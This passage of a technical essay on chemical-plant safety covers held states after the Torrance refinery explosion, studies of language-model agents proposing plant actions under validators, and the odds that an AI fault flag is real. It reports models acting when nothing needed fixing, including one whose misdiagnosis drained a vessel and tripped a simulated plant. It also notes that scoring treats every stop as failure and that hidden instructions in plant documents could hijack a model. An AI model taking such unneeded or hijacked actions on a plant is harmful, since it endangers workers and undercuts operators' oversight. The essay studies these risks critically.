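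In 2012 the refinery had run with even less steam, about 6,500 pounds an hour, without incident. But the catalyst plug was intact then, and the pressure in the column was about half as high. In 2015 light hydrocarbons were leaking into the column from a heat exchanger and raising its pressure. The reduced steam could no longer hold them back, and they flowed through the worn valve towards the precipitator. A gas alarm worn by a maintenance supervisor sounded at 8:07. More alarms followed at about 8:40, when operators began to evacuate the unit and increased the steam, but the vapour exploded eight minutes later.

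Four contractors sought first aid, and a large piece of debris landed near tanks containing hydrofluoric acid. CSB (2017) put the cost to California drivers at $2.4 billion, because the refinery ran at limited capacity for over a year.

The refinery used a carbon monoxide detector to warn of flammable gas approaching the precipitator. Engineers had assumed that any escaping hydrocarbons would partly burn in the hot regenerator and produce carbon monoxide, but in Safe Park the regenerator was too cool for that. Their hazard studies had considered the unit only while it was running, so they listed the worn valve as a purely financial risk.

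The CSB found four reasons why the unit stayed in Safe Park after staff knew about the valve. First, restarting from Safe Park was faster than restarting from a full stop. Second, the company believed that a complete shutdown might be more hazardous for its staff. Third, nobody had analysed the consequences of relying on steam alone. Fourth, no procedure required a shutdown when a barrier was lost. Supporters of held states also argue that a shutdown can be more hazardous, and this can be correct in general. At Torrance, people kept working in a state whose own danger nobody had assessed, partly because of this argument.

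The unit spent more than 42 hours in Safe Park with the worn valve and exploded only after people cut the steam, which supports the case for held states. A full shutdown can also be dangerous, as it was three years later at Husky's refinery, where a slide valve leaked. But operators usually hold a unit to repair something, and repairs open equipment and change flows, so the held state has to be safe during the repair.

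### What a held state needs

CSB's remedy is to measure the barriers directly. Instruments should measure the catalyst level, because the valve can be closed with no catalyst above it. They should also measure the pressure difference between the reactor and the column, because steam can flow even when the reactor isn't at the higher pressure. If either measurement falls below a set minimum, the crew or the control system should shut the unit down completely. CSB also recommended written procedures for every operating mode of ExxonMobil's American catalytic crackers, including standby. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021) records that the agency accepted the company's response.

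Together with the conditions for safe-parking, this suggests six criteria for a valid held state:

1. The crew can maintain it with the equipment that still works.
2. The plant can reach it before the faulty equipment is likely to fail.
3. It has its own operating limits, in quantities that instruments measure directly, with a prescribed action for each.
4. Someone verifies every barrier on entry and at fixed intervals afterwards.
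5. The crew can leave it in either direction, back to normal running or on to a full stop.
6. It has a maximum duration, after which the crew begins a full shutdown.

Safe Park met the first two conditions. The unit couldn't return to normal operation because the expander wouldn't turn. A full shutdown was possible, but nobody had decided when to start one.

The CSB didn't propose a maximum duration for Safe Park, but there is a case for one because the risks grow the longer a plant is held. A held state depends on services such as steam. If the steam supply fails once in ten years on average, the chance of losing it is about one in 2,000 during a 44-hour hold and one in 120 during a month. Liquids can also solidify, and small leaks can add up.

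Each held state also adds the cost of instruments, tests and training, and operators get little practice in a state they seldom use. A plant is probably safer with one or two held states that the crew has rehearsed than with a dozen that are only described in a manual.

### Holding the reactor with the worn cooling pump

In the hypothetical plant, the crew would hold by running the reactor cooler and with less feed until the standby pump is back in service in three days. Suppose they lower the temperature from 96 to 80 °C. If the liquid behaved like Mitsui's, a complete loss of cooling at 80 °C would leave about 12½ hours before a runaway, instead of about 1½ at 96 °C, provided the vessel contained no more unreacted material than before.

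That is hard to ensure, because cooling the liquid by 16 degrees slows the reaction about ninefold and unreacted feed accumulates. In a well-stirred reactor whose reaction rate is proportional to the amount of reactant left, the unreacted share is 1/(1 + *kτ*). Here *k* is the rate constant and *τ* is the average time the liquid spends in the vessel. If 10% normally stays unreacted, *kτ* is 9. At 80 °C it falls to about 1 unless the crew also reduces the feed, which increases *τ*. Once the reactor has settled, the figures are roughly these:

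| Temperature and feed | Unreacted share | Time to runaway without cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 96 °C, normal feed | 10% | 1½ hours |
| 80 °C, normal feed | 50% | 2½ hours |
| 80 °C, half the feed | 33% | Just under 4 hours |
| 80 °C, one-ninth of the feed | 10% | 12½ hours |

Cooling the reactor and halving the feed gain only a little over two hours and leave more than three times as much reactant to drive a runaway. The crew should therefore reduce the feed well before lowering the temperature, and do so in small steps because the cold feed also helps cool the vessel.

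These are also the first steps of an orderly shutdown, so the crew can put off deciding whether to stop completely. The worn pump is still needed for several hours. The limits for the hold would cover the temperature at the top and bottom of the liquid, the water flow, and the share of unreacted material in regular samples. The crew would open the fire-main connection and measure its flow before relying on it. If the standby pump isn't back after three days, they shut down.

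Holding the plant at a reduced rate is better than either stopping this morning or running at full rate for three days, provided the plant's engineers worked out these figures beforehand and the operators have practised the hold. It gives the crew much more time if the pump fails, and it may avoid a restart. Without that preparation, the crew would be inventing a new operating mode while depending on a pump they don't trust, and the shutdown procedure they already know is safer.

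## The case for letting software act within fixed limits

Moving a reactor into a held state takes a series of small decisions, which the crew may have to make at night with several alarms sounding. Some researchers would give these decisions to software. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, claims that a general-purpose reasoning model can do this part of the operator's job without special training. A reasoning model is a large language model (software that generates text from patterns it has learned) that works through intermediate steps before answering. Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, says that the model must choose only from a short list of actions and that a separate program must check each choice before the plant carries it out.

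He contrasts chemical plants with driverless trains, which can handle most problems by stopping. Stopping a plant loses production and requires a hazardous restart, so somebody has to steer the plant through the upset while it runs.

### Why the software only proposes

Protective controllers, cutbacks and safe-parking handle faults that engineers foresaw. The argument for language models is that they could help with unforeseen ones. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) point out that such faults have no ready-made recovery. The knowledge needed to devise one is scattered across piping diagrams, interlock lists, operating limits and informal procedures, all of which a language model can read.

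A language model can also name equipment that doesn't exist, propose an impossible action or ignore the limits of a valve. Vyas and colleagues therefore never let it act on the plant directly. The model proposes an action, and a separate program, the validator, accepts or rejects it. They consider the validator the most important design choice in the system.

A validator can check a proposed action in two ways. A symbolic validator compares the proposal with a written description of the plant. It checks, for example, that the named pump exists and that the valve may open in the present operating mode. This takes very little computation, but it can't predict what the process will do. A simulation-based validator copies the current state of the plant into a model, applies the action and calculates the result. If the cooling valve is already fully open, the simulation shows that the plant can't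 reach a lower temperature target, while a symbolic check would have accepted that target. Simulation is slower, so the software gets fewer attempts.

When the attempts run out, an engineered fallback takes over. In a related paper, *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), the plant's safety system takes control if no acceptable plan emerges in time. This default is reasonable for a plant that can stop safely. But where an abrupt stop is dangerous, each rejected proposal takes time the crew could have spent on an orderly shutdown, and the sequence may end in a trip. The fallback at such a plant should be an orderly shutdown or a held state, and it has to begin while there is still time to complete it.

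The tutorial also lists cases where a language model is the wrong tool: when a set of rules already covers the problem, when the process needs a response within milliseconds, and when so few faults are possible that ordinary programmed responses are enough.

### One decision, step by step

In Alhazmi's design, a decision goes through these steps:

1. **Trigger.** A new alarm calls the model, and so does a routine check every two hours. Calls are at least 15 minutes apart, with a maximum of 12 in each 48-hour test.
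2. **Summary.** Ordinary software converts the measurements into what an operator would want to know, such as the distance to each limit, the time left at the present trend, and which valves can open no further.
3. **Proposal.** The model may first try out an action on a simulator. It then returns one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action. It can change one of nine controller targets, switch on a protective controller, start one of four prepared procedures, begin an orderly shutdown or do nothing. The procedures include a 25% or 50% cut in production and a move to the lowest stable rate. The model can't move a valve directly.
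4. **Validation.** The validator checks the size of the change, the time since the last one and the number of actions so far. For changes to targets and controllers, it also simulates the next six hours with and without the action. It rejects the action if the plant would trip only with it, or would trip more than six minutes earlier with it. It also rejects an action that would erode certain pressure or temperature margins more than doing nothing would.
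5. **Revision.** If the validator rejects the proposal, it gives the reasons and the model may try once more.
6. **Execution.** The action takes effect after three simulated minutes. The ordinary controllers carry it out, and the trips remain in service throughout.

The plant may already be heading for a trip, so the validator compares each action with doing nothing. If it rejected every action predicted to end in a trip, it would also reject one that delays the trip by several hours.

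### The test on the Tennessee Eastman process

Alhazmi tested the design on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation, based on a real plant, that control researchers have used for decades. He ran each of 13 scenarios three times with different random measurement errors, giving 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours each. The basic control system could handle five of the scenarios alone. In another five, a disturbance led to a high-pressure trip under that system. The last three required a change in product composition that the system could not make.

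Under basic control, the plant stayed within its limits in 24 of the 39 episodes and tripped in the other 15. It stayed within them in all 39 when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 made the decisions, and also when DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much cheaper model, made them. The count was 38 for Sonnet-5 with less reasoning and 37 for GLM-5.2.

In one episode, the mixture of reactants drifted and set off a pressure alarm after 2.9 hours. The model switched on controllers that correct the mixture, cut production and adjusted the liquid level in the reactor. With basic control alone, the plant would have tripped at about six hours.

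However, Alhazmi created the "basic" system by switching off two parts of a published control scheme, and the model was allowed to switch them back on. The complete scheme also kept the plant within limits in all 39 episodes. A short table of fixed rules did the same in the episodes where the plant would otherwise have tripped. The rules cut production when the pressure became critical and switched on the disabled controllers if an alarm persisted. The model was far better than the rules at naming the cause, but this did not improve the outcome for the plant. Alhazmi acknowledges that upsets with no prepared remedy would be a harder test.

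The models also acted when they didn't need to. They took at least one action in 42 of the 60 episodes that basic control could handle. The actions did no harm in 41 of these. In the other, GLM-5.2 misdiagnosed a passing disturbance as a combination of faults, and its corrections drained a vessel until the plant tripped.

Whether such a system prevents more trips than it causes depends on how common minor upsets are at the plant relative to serious ones. If it prevents nearly every trip in a serious upset and causes one trip in every 60 minor upsets, it causes more trips than it prevents only where minor upsets are more than about 60 times as common as serious ones. The figure of one in 60 is based on a single event, so the true figure could be very different. For an owner who already has the complete control scheme, the system would add trips without preventing any.

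Alhazmi repeated the Sonnet-5 runs without the validator, and the plant again stayed within its limits in all 39. He concludes that the good decisions came from the model, not the validator. But the experiment barely tested the validator, since the simulation check rejected nothing in the original Sonnet-5 runs. Three trips occurred across all four configurations, each after a series of actions that had individually passed the checks. The simulator had no information about the true disturbance, and the validator never examined the series as a whole.

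Fifteen recoveries in 15 episodes is also a small sample. Even if the episodes were independent, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence, and three runs of the same scenario are hardly independent. The test therefore doesn't establish that the software fails less often than the one time in ten that HSE assumes for an operator, and Alhazmi didn't test any people for comparison.

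The scenarios included no failed sensors, valves or pumps, so the test says least about the situation that an AI flag reports.

### The test with failing equipment

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates equipment faults in an imaginary plant that turns isopropanol into acetone in a heated reactor and separates the products in a distillation column. The plant has five pairs of duty and standby pumps and 11 interlocks. Each of the 20 scenarios contains one to three faults, such as a stopped pump, a restricted valve, a pressure sensor that reads low, a leaking drum, or a condenser that has lost most of its cooling.

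Without any intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The researchers then let four small language models change controller targets and the feed rate, start standby pumps, and operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling. They compared five ways of checking the proposals. In the main series, a model acted when a fault appeared and again only if another pump failed or a new top-priority alarm sounded. The plant stopped this many times in 20 scenarios:

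| Model | No validator | Second language-model call as judge | Simulation | Rule checks | Rule checks and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

All the configurations limited the models to the same set of commands and rejected any that the plant couldn't execute. The rule checks also required each proposal to cite trusted measurements, name the hazard and follow the written procedure.

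For the first three models, the number of stops fell to between five and eight with validation and to seven without it. Most of the improvement therefore came from taking action, whether or not it was validated. For example, when a duty pump failed, the standby pump had to start, and a conventional automatic switch could also do that. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance.

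The choice of validator mattered more for Llama, the smallest model. Rule checks nearly halved its stops, from 13 to 7. A judge made things worse, perhaps because it was the same model and made the same errors. The rule checks may have helped by making Llama fill in a structured record, rather than by rejecting bad actions. When a single pump failed, Llama started the standby pump within two and a half minutes with the checks, but did nothing without them.

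Validation made a larger difference in a separate series in which GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes. The plant stopped nine times without a validator, 11 times with a judge, and five times with either simulation or rule checks alone. In one case, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking. The unvalidated model lowered the drum's target level, which made the plant draw off even more liquid. The plant tripped at 23 minutes, half the time it would have taken without any intervention. With simulation, the system reduced the feed and the amount of liquid returning to the column, which kept the drum from running dry until the leak ended.

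When rule checks and simulation were combined, the test used a margin *m* for each protective limit. For an upper limit *L*, a normal value *s*₀ and a present value *s*,

*m* = (*L* − *s*) / (*L* − *s*₀).

The margin is 1 in normal running and 0 at the limit. The validator found the smallest margin over the next 30 minutes, with and without the action. It rejected an action that would cross a limit or reduce the smallest margin by more than 0.2. Suppose a reactor normally runs at 96 °C and trips at 104 °C. If its temperature would peak at 98 °C without the action, the smallest margin is 0.75. An action that let it reach 100 °C would reduce the smallest margin by 0.25, to 0.5, so the validator would reject it.

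In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, a separate analysis found that no single permitted action would keep the plant within its limits. A sequence of actions or extra equipment might have done so, but otherwise the right response was to call for help. There was little time for that, since the plant tripped 9 to 13 minutes after the first fault.

Vyas and Mercangöz also paused the simulated plant's clock during each decision, so the models had unlimited time to respond. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, an unattended plant tripped in just under seven minutes. Mistral with the simulation validator averaged 405 seconds per decision on the researchers' computer, so it would probably have been too late in real time. GPT-5 nano with rule checks took 28 seconds.

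### When every stop counts as a loss

Both experiments count continued running as success. In Alhazmi's test, an orderly shutdown scores zero, the same as a trip. A controller designed only to maximize this score would never shut the plant down, because continuing to run might score higher and couldn't score lower.

Alhazmi did not train the models on the score, and his instructions rank safety above production, so the scoring probably didn't cause their behaviour. It does limit what the results can show. He chose the serious scenarios so that the complete control scheme could keep the plant running in all of them. None required a shutdown, and no model ordered one. The results therefore can't distinguish a model that is good at recovering from one that wouldn't order a shutdown even when it was needed.

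The *OperAItor* models couldn't order a shutdown. Vyas and Mercangöz counted every stop as a $20,000 loss, and stops made up about 90% of the total loss in the runs without a model. An early call for help that led to a controlled stop would have cost the same as continuing to run until the plant tripped.

In a plant that is dangerous to stop abruptly, an abrupt shutdown, or trip, is much riskier than an orderly one. Suppose an orderly shutdown and restart carry a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident, and a trip carries a one in 50 chance. Suppose also that software tries to keep the plant running and succeeds nine times out of ten, but each failure ends in a trip. The chance of an accident is then one in 500, which is 20 times the chance with an orderly shutdown at the outset. The software would have to fail no more than once in 200 attempts to be as safe as the orderly shutdown. Showing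 this with 95% confidence would take about 600 independent attempts without a failure.

Different figures could reverse the answer. If an orderly shutdown also had a one in 50 chance of causing an accident, a recovery that worked nine times out of ten would be much safer. The current scores can't distinguish these plants. A better test would separately count runs that end in normal operation, a held state, an orderly shutdown, a trip or damage. It would also include faults for which stopping is correct, so researchers could see how often a model stops too late and how often it stops unnecessarily.

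### What official guidance and standards allow

Cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from seven countries are much more cautious. In guidance that CISA published with them on 3 December 2025, they conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. A model may produce a plausible but false reading or respond too slowly. The agencies want owners to limit how much AI controls equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They also want every AI function to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

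CISA and its partners still list small predictive models inside local controllers among the established or potential uses of AI, for tasks such as detecting anomalies and keeping equipment in a known safe state. They expect language models to be used mostly in business networks, away from the process.

Supporters of bounded software can reply that adjusting a controller's target isn't a safety decision, because an independent system can still trip the plant. Alhazmi's design leaves that system in place. This reply is strong for a plant that can trip safely, since the worst result of a bad action there is usually lost production. It is much weaker for a reactor like Mitsui's, which a trip doesn't make safe. If GLM-5.2's needless trip had happened there, the software would have created the hazard.

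International standards bodies have begun to address such designs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and a conventional safety function that protects equipment controlled by AI. Bounded software with a separate trip belongs to the last category. The certification company Nemko stresses in *ISO/IEC TR 5469* (Nemko Digital) that the 2024 document offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

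Technical specification 22440 is meant to supply the requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists the first part in *Artificial intelligence* as a project that started in February 2025. It covers AI within safety functions and conventional functions that keep an AI system safe. Comments on a draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

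Neither experiment supports a claim to a safety integrity level. Alhazmi explicitly makes no such claim, and Vyas and Mercangöz say that none of their validators certifies safety. An owner therefore has no basis for counting the software as a layer of protection. In the earlier example of three layers, adding software assumed to miss one failure in ten would raise the calculated time between unstopped failures from 1,100 years to 11,000, without evidence for the tenfold increase. The software might also rely on the same faulty sensor as the control system. In both simulations the interlocks responded to the true state of the plant, which no real instrument is guaranteed to report.

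### From simulation to a real plant

Alhazmi notes that no published study has measured how well this kind of language-model control carries over from simulation to a real process. CISA's guidance entry on local controllers suggests that simpler models are already used close to equipment, but it doesn't name any plants or report results.

The software can respond only to what its summary contains, which is likely to cause difficulty. When Alhazmi asked for a different product composition, the summary gave the target and the measurement but not the difference between them. In one scenario, the model did nothing in any of the three runs, and the product ended up almost 14 percentage points from its target. After Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the model corrected the composition every time. Mitsui's main screen misled the operator by leaving out the nitrogen flow, and a summary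 with the same omission could mislead the software.

More information doesn't always help, however. Vyas and Mercangöz gave GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini extra descriptions of the plant in six scenarios that had ended badly. In several runs, both still proposed sending more liquid back to the column while the drum supplying that liquid was running dry.

The software also needs maintenance. Vyas and colleagues expect the largest cost to be maintaining the plant description that the model consults, which people have to review wherever it affects safety. A supplier may change a model without notice, so they recommend keeping to one version and replaying a set of recorded faults before each update. They also recommend logging every proposal, the validator's result and the outcome. They warn that once a model reads plant documents, an attacker could hide instructions in them.

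A plant owner could test the software without giving it any control. The software would receive live data and record what it would have done, and engineers would compare this record with what the operators did and what happened next. Such a trial can reveal needless actions, late decisions and proposals that couldn't be carried out. It can't show how the plant would have responded to an action nobody took, and serious faults are so rare that the trial might run for years without one. A fair comparison would also need a simulator that gives the software and the operators the same information in real time.

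### Software for the worn cooling pump

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas and colleagues tested language models on a simulated case that resembles the hypothetical plant, a set of mixing tanks whose main pump was degraded. GPT-4o-mini failed in five of ten runs. It switched on all the right equipment but often switched on the degraded pump too. Telling it about its mistakes fixed fewer than half of the runs that needed correcting. The slightly newer GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten. An owner can prevent this error by removing the suspect pump from the list of permitted actions, but the hypothetical plant's reactor has no other pump to use.

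Choosing what to check is also difficult. Suppose the software proposes lowering the reactor from 96 to 80 °C at the normal feed rate. A validator that checks only temperature would approve, because the reactor moves away from its trip limit. But unreacted material would eventually rise from 10% to 50% of the feed. If the liquid spends eight hours in the vessel on average and cools quickly, the share reaches only about 15% after 30 minutes, so a 30-minute simulation would miss most of the increase. The share reaches 41% after six hours, but a six-hour simulation would catch the problem only if the engineers had set a limit on unreacted material, which conventional trips seldom measure.

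The plant's engineers foresaw the failure of this pump, and the useful responses are few. By the tutorial's own criteria, fixed rules are a better choice here than a language model. They could divide the work like this, again with invented figures:

| Action | Who or what starts it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the feed by 5% | Software, without asking | Vibration is above 4.0 mm/s. At most one cut an hour, down to 80% of the normal feed. The operator can cancel it. |
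| Open the fire-main connection | Fixed logic, with the dedicated operator as backup | Cooling-water flow is below its safe minimum. |
| Lower the reactor temperature | Operator | The feed is already well below normal, and a sample shows no build-up of unreacted material. |
| Begin an orderly shutdown | Operator | The plant reaches any limit in the risk assessment, such as vibration of 4.5 mm/s. |

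Four cuts would reduce the heat from the reaction by about 18% and give the crew a head start on either holding the plant steady or shutting it down. If the flag is false, the plant loses up to a fifth of its output until someone cancels the cuts.

Fixed logic could open the fire-main connection in time even at 120 °C, where the dedicated operator would be too slow. It needs only one flow measurement and one valve, so engineers can test it on the real plant before relying on it.

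## How much an AI flag should count in the decision

Someone who favors stopping first would begin a shutdown when the AI flags a fault in the last safeguard, while an assessment team would treat the fault as unconfirmed and investigate. They may disagree about how likely the flag is to be right, or about how dangerous each response is. A short calculation, using invented figures for the cooling pump, can separate these two questions.

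### What a flag is worth by itself

A model's detection rate is the share of real faults that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free machines that it flags. The base rate is the share of all machines that have the fault.

Suppose a company has 1,000 pumps like this one and 1% of them have a badly worn bearing. The model detects 90% of the worn bearings and falsely flags 5% of the sound pumps. It therefore flags nine of the ten worn pumps and about 50 of the 990 sound ones. Only nine of the roughly 59 flags are correct, so a flagged pump has about a 15% chance of being worn.

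The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the flag, the odds of a fault are 1 to 99. A flag is 18 times as likely from a worn pump as from a sound one (90% divided by 5%), so it raises the odds to 18 to 99, a 15% chance. If the model monitored only pumps that were overdue for an overhaul, and 10% of those were worn, the same flag would mean a 67% chance of a fault.

A false-alarm rate means little without a time period. If a model scores a healthy pump every minute and 5% of the scores cross the threshold, that pump produces 72 false flags a day. The plant needs the false-alarm rate per pump over the same period as the base rate, such as a month.

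The plant's own history is more direct evidence, but there is rarely enough of it. In the example risk-acceptance record, inspections confirmed two of last year's four flags. That suggests a 50% chance that a flag is correct, but with only four flags, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 93%.

### What a field check adds

Suppose the technician's handheld instrument shows high vibration, a reading five times as likely from a worn pump as from a sound one. The odds of a real fault then rise from 18:99 to 90:99, a probability of about 48%.

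If 75% of worn pumps and 15% of sound ones give a high reading, a normal reading lowers the chance that the pump is worn from 15% to about 5%. That is still about five times the original 1%, so one normal reading doesn't show that the pump is sound.

The factor of five is valid only if the check adds information the model didn't use. The model used vibration from the same bearing. A second vibration measurement can rule out a broken sensor, but if the pump is shaking because its load has changed, both instruments will show it. The plant should therefore estimate the factor from pumps that the model has already flagged.

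A more specific measurement is better evidence. Damage to a bearing's outer ring produces vibration at a frequency that engineers can calculate from the bearing's dimensions and speed. For a test motor running at 1,796 revolutions a minute in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026), the calculated frequency was 107.3 hertz, and the measurements had a peak at 108.4 hertz that was more than 23 times as strong as the background. A change in load is unlikely to produce a peak at that frequency.

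### When the chance is high enough to stop

Let *p* now be the chance that the fault is real, and define three accident probabilities:

- *c* is the chance of a serious accident if the plant continues with a real fault. It includes accidents in any shutdown that the fault later forces.
- *s*₀ is the chance of a serious accident from an abrupt stop and restart if there is no fault.
- *s*₁ is the same chance if the fault is real.

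Assume that continuing with a sound pump adds no risk, and that all the accidents would be equally bad. Continuing then carries a risk of *pc*, and stopping carries a risk of *ps*₁ + (1 − *p*)*s*₀. Stopping is safer when

*pc* > *ps*₁ + (1 − *p*)*s*₀,

which, provided *c* is greater than *s*₁, is the same as

*p* > *s*₀ / (*c* − *s*₁ + *s*₀).

If *c* is 0.005 and both *s*₀ and *s*₁ are 0.001, the threshold is 20%. The flag and the high field reading together (48%) justify an abrupt stop, but the flag alone (15%) doesn't.

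The check is worth waiting for in this case. If the crew can only continue or stop abruptly, continuing on the flag alone carries a risk of 7.7 in 10,000. Checking first and stopping only if the reading is high lowers the risk to 4.3 in 10,000. Waiting an hour for the technician adds about 0.1 in 10,000 if the danger is spread evenly over the three days, and more if the bearing is deteriorating quickly.

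Suppose the stop needs the failing pump, as it does when the vessel is full of reacting liquid. If that raises *s*₁ to 0.005, the threshold becomes 100%, so no *p* below certainty justifies an abrupt stop. A better detector wouldn't help, because when the fault is real, stopping abruptly is as dangerous as continuing.

A tested backup can also rule out an abrupt stop by making it safer to continue. If the fire-main connection reduces *c* to 0.0005, continuing with a real fault is safer than an abrupt stop at 0.001, whatever the value of *p*. People who disagree about whether to stop could therefore agree about the flag but disagree about *c* and *s*₁.

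### Gentler options and unequal harm

The same formula works for an orderly shutdown, with different values. Suppose an orderly shutdown and restart carries a risk of one in 10,000 with a sound pump. A worn pump has to last through eight hours of shutdown instead of 72 hours of running, which adds one-ninth of *c* to that risk. The threshold is then only about 2%, so the flag alone is enough to justify an orderly shutdown.

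For a held state, suppose the risk is 0.5 in 10,000 with a sound pump, because the crew avoids a restart, and 8 in 10,000 with a worn one. The accident risks per 10,000 decisions are then:

| Evidence | Chance the fault is real | Continue | Hold | Orderly shutdown | Abrupt shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 1% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Flag and normal field reading | 5% | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10 |
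| Flag only | 15% | 7.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Flag and high field reading | 48% | 23.8 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 10 |

With these figures, an abrupt shutdown is never the best choice. After a flag, holding and an orderly shutdown are both much safer than continuing at full rate. The difference between holding and an orderly shutdown is too small to matter, given how rough the inputs are.

If some accidents would be worse than others, reviewers have to multiply the probability of each accident by its harm. Suppose an accident while the plant is running would do three times as much harm as one during a stop, because more people are nearby. The threshold for an abrupt stop then falls from 20% to about 7%, and the flag alone is enough to justify stopping. If an accident during the stop would instead be three times as harmful, the threshold rises to 60%, and even the high field reading isn't enough. Lost production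 can count only as far as the ALARP test allows.

### The objection to deciding by averages

A safety engineer could object that nobody should decide how to handle a possible catastrophe by comparing averages based on guesses. The guesses greatly affect the result. If the base rate is 0.2% instead of 1%, the flag means a 3.5% chance of a real fault, and if it is 5%, the chance is 49%. If *c* is 0.002, the threshold for an abrupt stop is 50%, and if it is 0.02, the threshold is 5%. Reasonable people could therefore use the formula to defend opposite decisions. The option with the lowest average risk may also be too dangerous to accept.

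The engineer might prefer the option with the least bad worst case. If the fault is real, the risks in the example are 50 in 10,000 for continuing, 10 for an abrupt shutdown, 8 for holding and about 6.6 for an orderly shutdown. This rule favours an orderly shutdown, and the engineer can apply it without estimating *p*.

But it also requires a shutdown for every flag, however unreliable the model is. Across the 1,000 pumps, the company would have about 0.011 accidents on average if it shut down in an orderly way for all 59 flags, 0.045 if it ignored them all, and 0.059 if it shut down abruptly each time. Abrupt shutdowns would therefore be worse than ignoring the flags. The average describes the rule fairly because a company applies its rule to many flags, even though each crew faces the decision only once.

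When stopping and continuing can both end in catastrophe, a crew told only to be cautious still doesn't know which to choose. The calculation is most useful when done beforehand, to find out which guesses change the answer. If an orderly shutdown is available and fairly safe, the threshold for using it is so low that the flag's exact accuracy hardly matters. If only an abrupt stop remains, the threshold depends too much on the guesses to settle the decision by itself. The plant would then gain more from improving the stop or adding a backup than from a more accurate model.

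### How accurate the detectors are

The invented model, with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, is better than many in recent tests. Researchers often report ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty sample a higher score than a normal one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) reports an average of about 0.77 across all 20 faults in the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. Most studies leave out faults 3, 9 and 15, which researchers widely regard as undetectable, and this raises their averages.

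Before a crew can use an ROC-AUC, it has to be converted into a detection rate at a given false-alarm rate. If the scores of normal and faulty samples follow bell curves of equal width, an ROC-AUC of 0.77 means the detector catches only about 27% of faults at a 5% false-alarm rate. With a 1% base rate, a flag from that detector would raise the probability of a fault to about 5%, compared with 15% for the invented model, which would have an ROC-AUC of about 0.98. The conversion is rough because 0.77 is an average over faults that are easy to detect and faults that are nearly impossible to detect.

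Early warnings are also less accurate. Amblard and colleagues measured how well their learned rules distinguished each failure in the simulated ethylene oxide process from the other conditions. The average score was 0.81 two seconds after the failure began and 0.98 after 20 seconds. With readings from six seconds, the average was 0.92 for six types of failure and 0.88 for ten. They assumed no two failures happened at once.

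Results from simulators may not apply to real plants. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) tests detectors on a real pilot-scale distillation column because simulators don't reproduce the noise, complexity and irregular faults of industrial plants. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), a security study, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test facility. It found that the high detection rates from the simulator did not carry over to the real equipment.

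Companies usually keep real process data private. *NoBOOM*, a collection of chemical-process data for testing detectors, includes labelled data from a running process at BASF. Ferre, Arweiler and colleagues published data from continuous distillation, and *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) offers similar data from a small laboratory plant. These collections make tests more realistic, but laboratory data can't provide the base rate of faults in a working plant because researchers can create as many faults as they need.

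### When a language model interprets the flag

Some proposed systems put a large language model between the detector and the operator to combine the detector's diagnosis with other evidence into one answer. Kim tested seven language models in this role on 150 simulated Tennessee Eastman runs, 25 normal and 25 for each of five faults. The detector, which he calls the specialist, was a conventional statistical classifier.

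The specialist was correct in 83% of runs and the language models alone in 65%. Combined, they were correct in 77%, which was worse than the specialist alone. Always choosing the correct answer when either source had it would have given a score of 93%.

The language models mostly failed by not adopting the specialist's correct answers. In 295 cases the specialist was right and the language model had been wrong, and the combined answer stayed wrong in 140 of them. The reverse was true in 99 cases, and the combined answer became wrong in only 15 of those. Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted a correction. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of them, but it also gave up most of its own correct answers when the specialist was wrong. Telling the models not to defer automatically to either source reduced the number of correct answers lost from 15 to six but raised the number of missed corrections from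 140 to 161.

Accuracy in this test is a poor guide to what a flag is worth, because only one run in six was normal. The specialist reported a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs. Kim's counts give the following results, in which the last column shows how often a reported fault would be real if only 1% of runs were faulty:

| Source of the diagnosis | Correct in all runs | Fault reported in normal runs | Fault correctly named in faulty runs | Chance a reported fault is real at a 1% base rate |
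|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 83% | 56% | 91% | Under 2% |
| Language models alone | 65% | 5% | 59% | 11–18% |
| Combined | 77% | 10% | 75% | 7–9% |

The specialist has the highest accuracy, but its flags would be by far the least informative. Kim warns against reading his error rates as alarm frequencies in a plant, and 25 normal runs are a small sample. He also chose the specialist partly because it made enough mistakes to study. The ranking may therefore not hold elsewhere, but a plant owner should still ask any supplier how often the system reports a fault when nothing is wrong.

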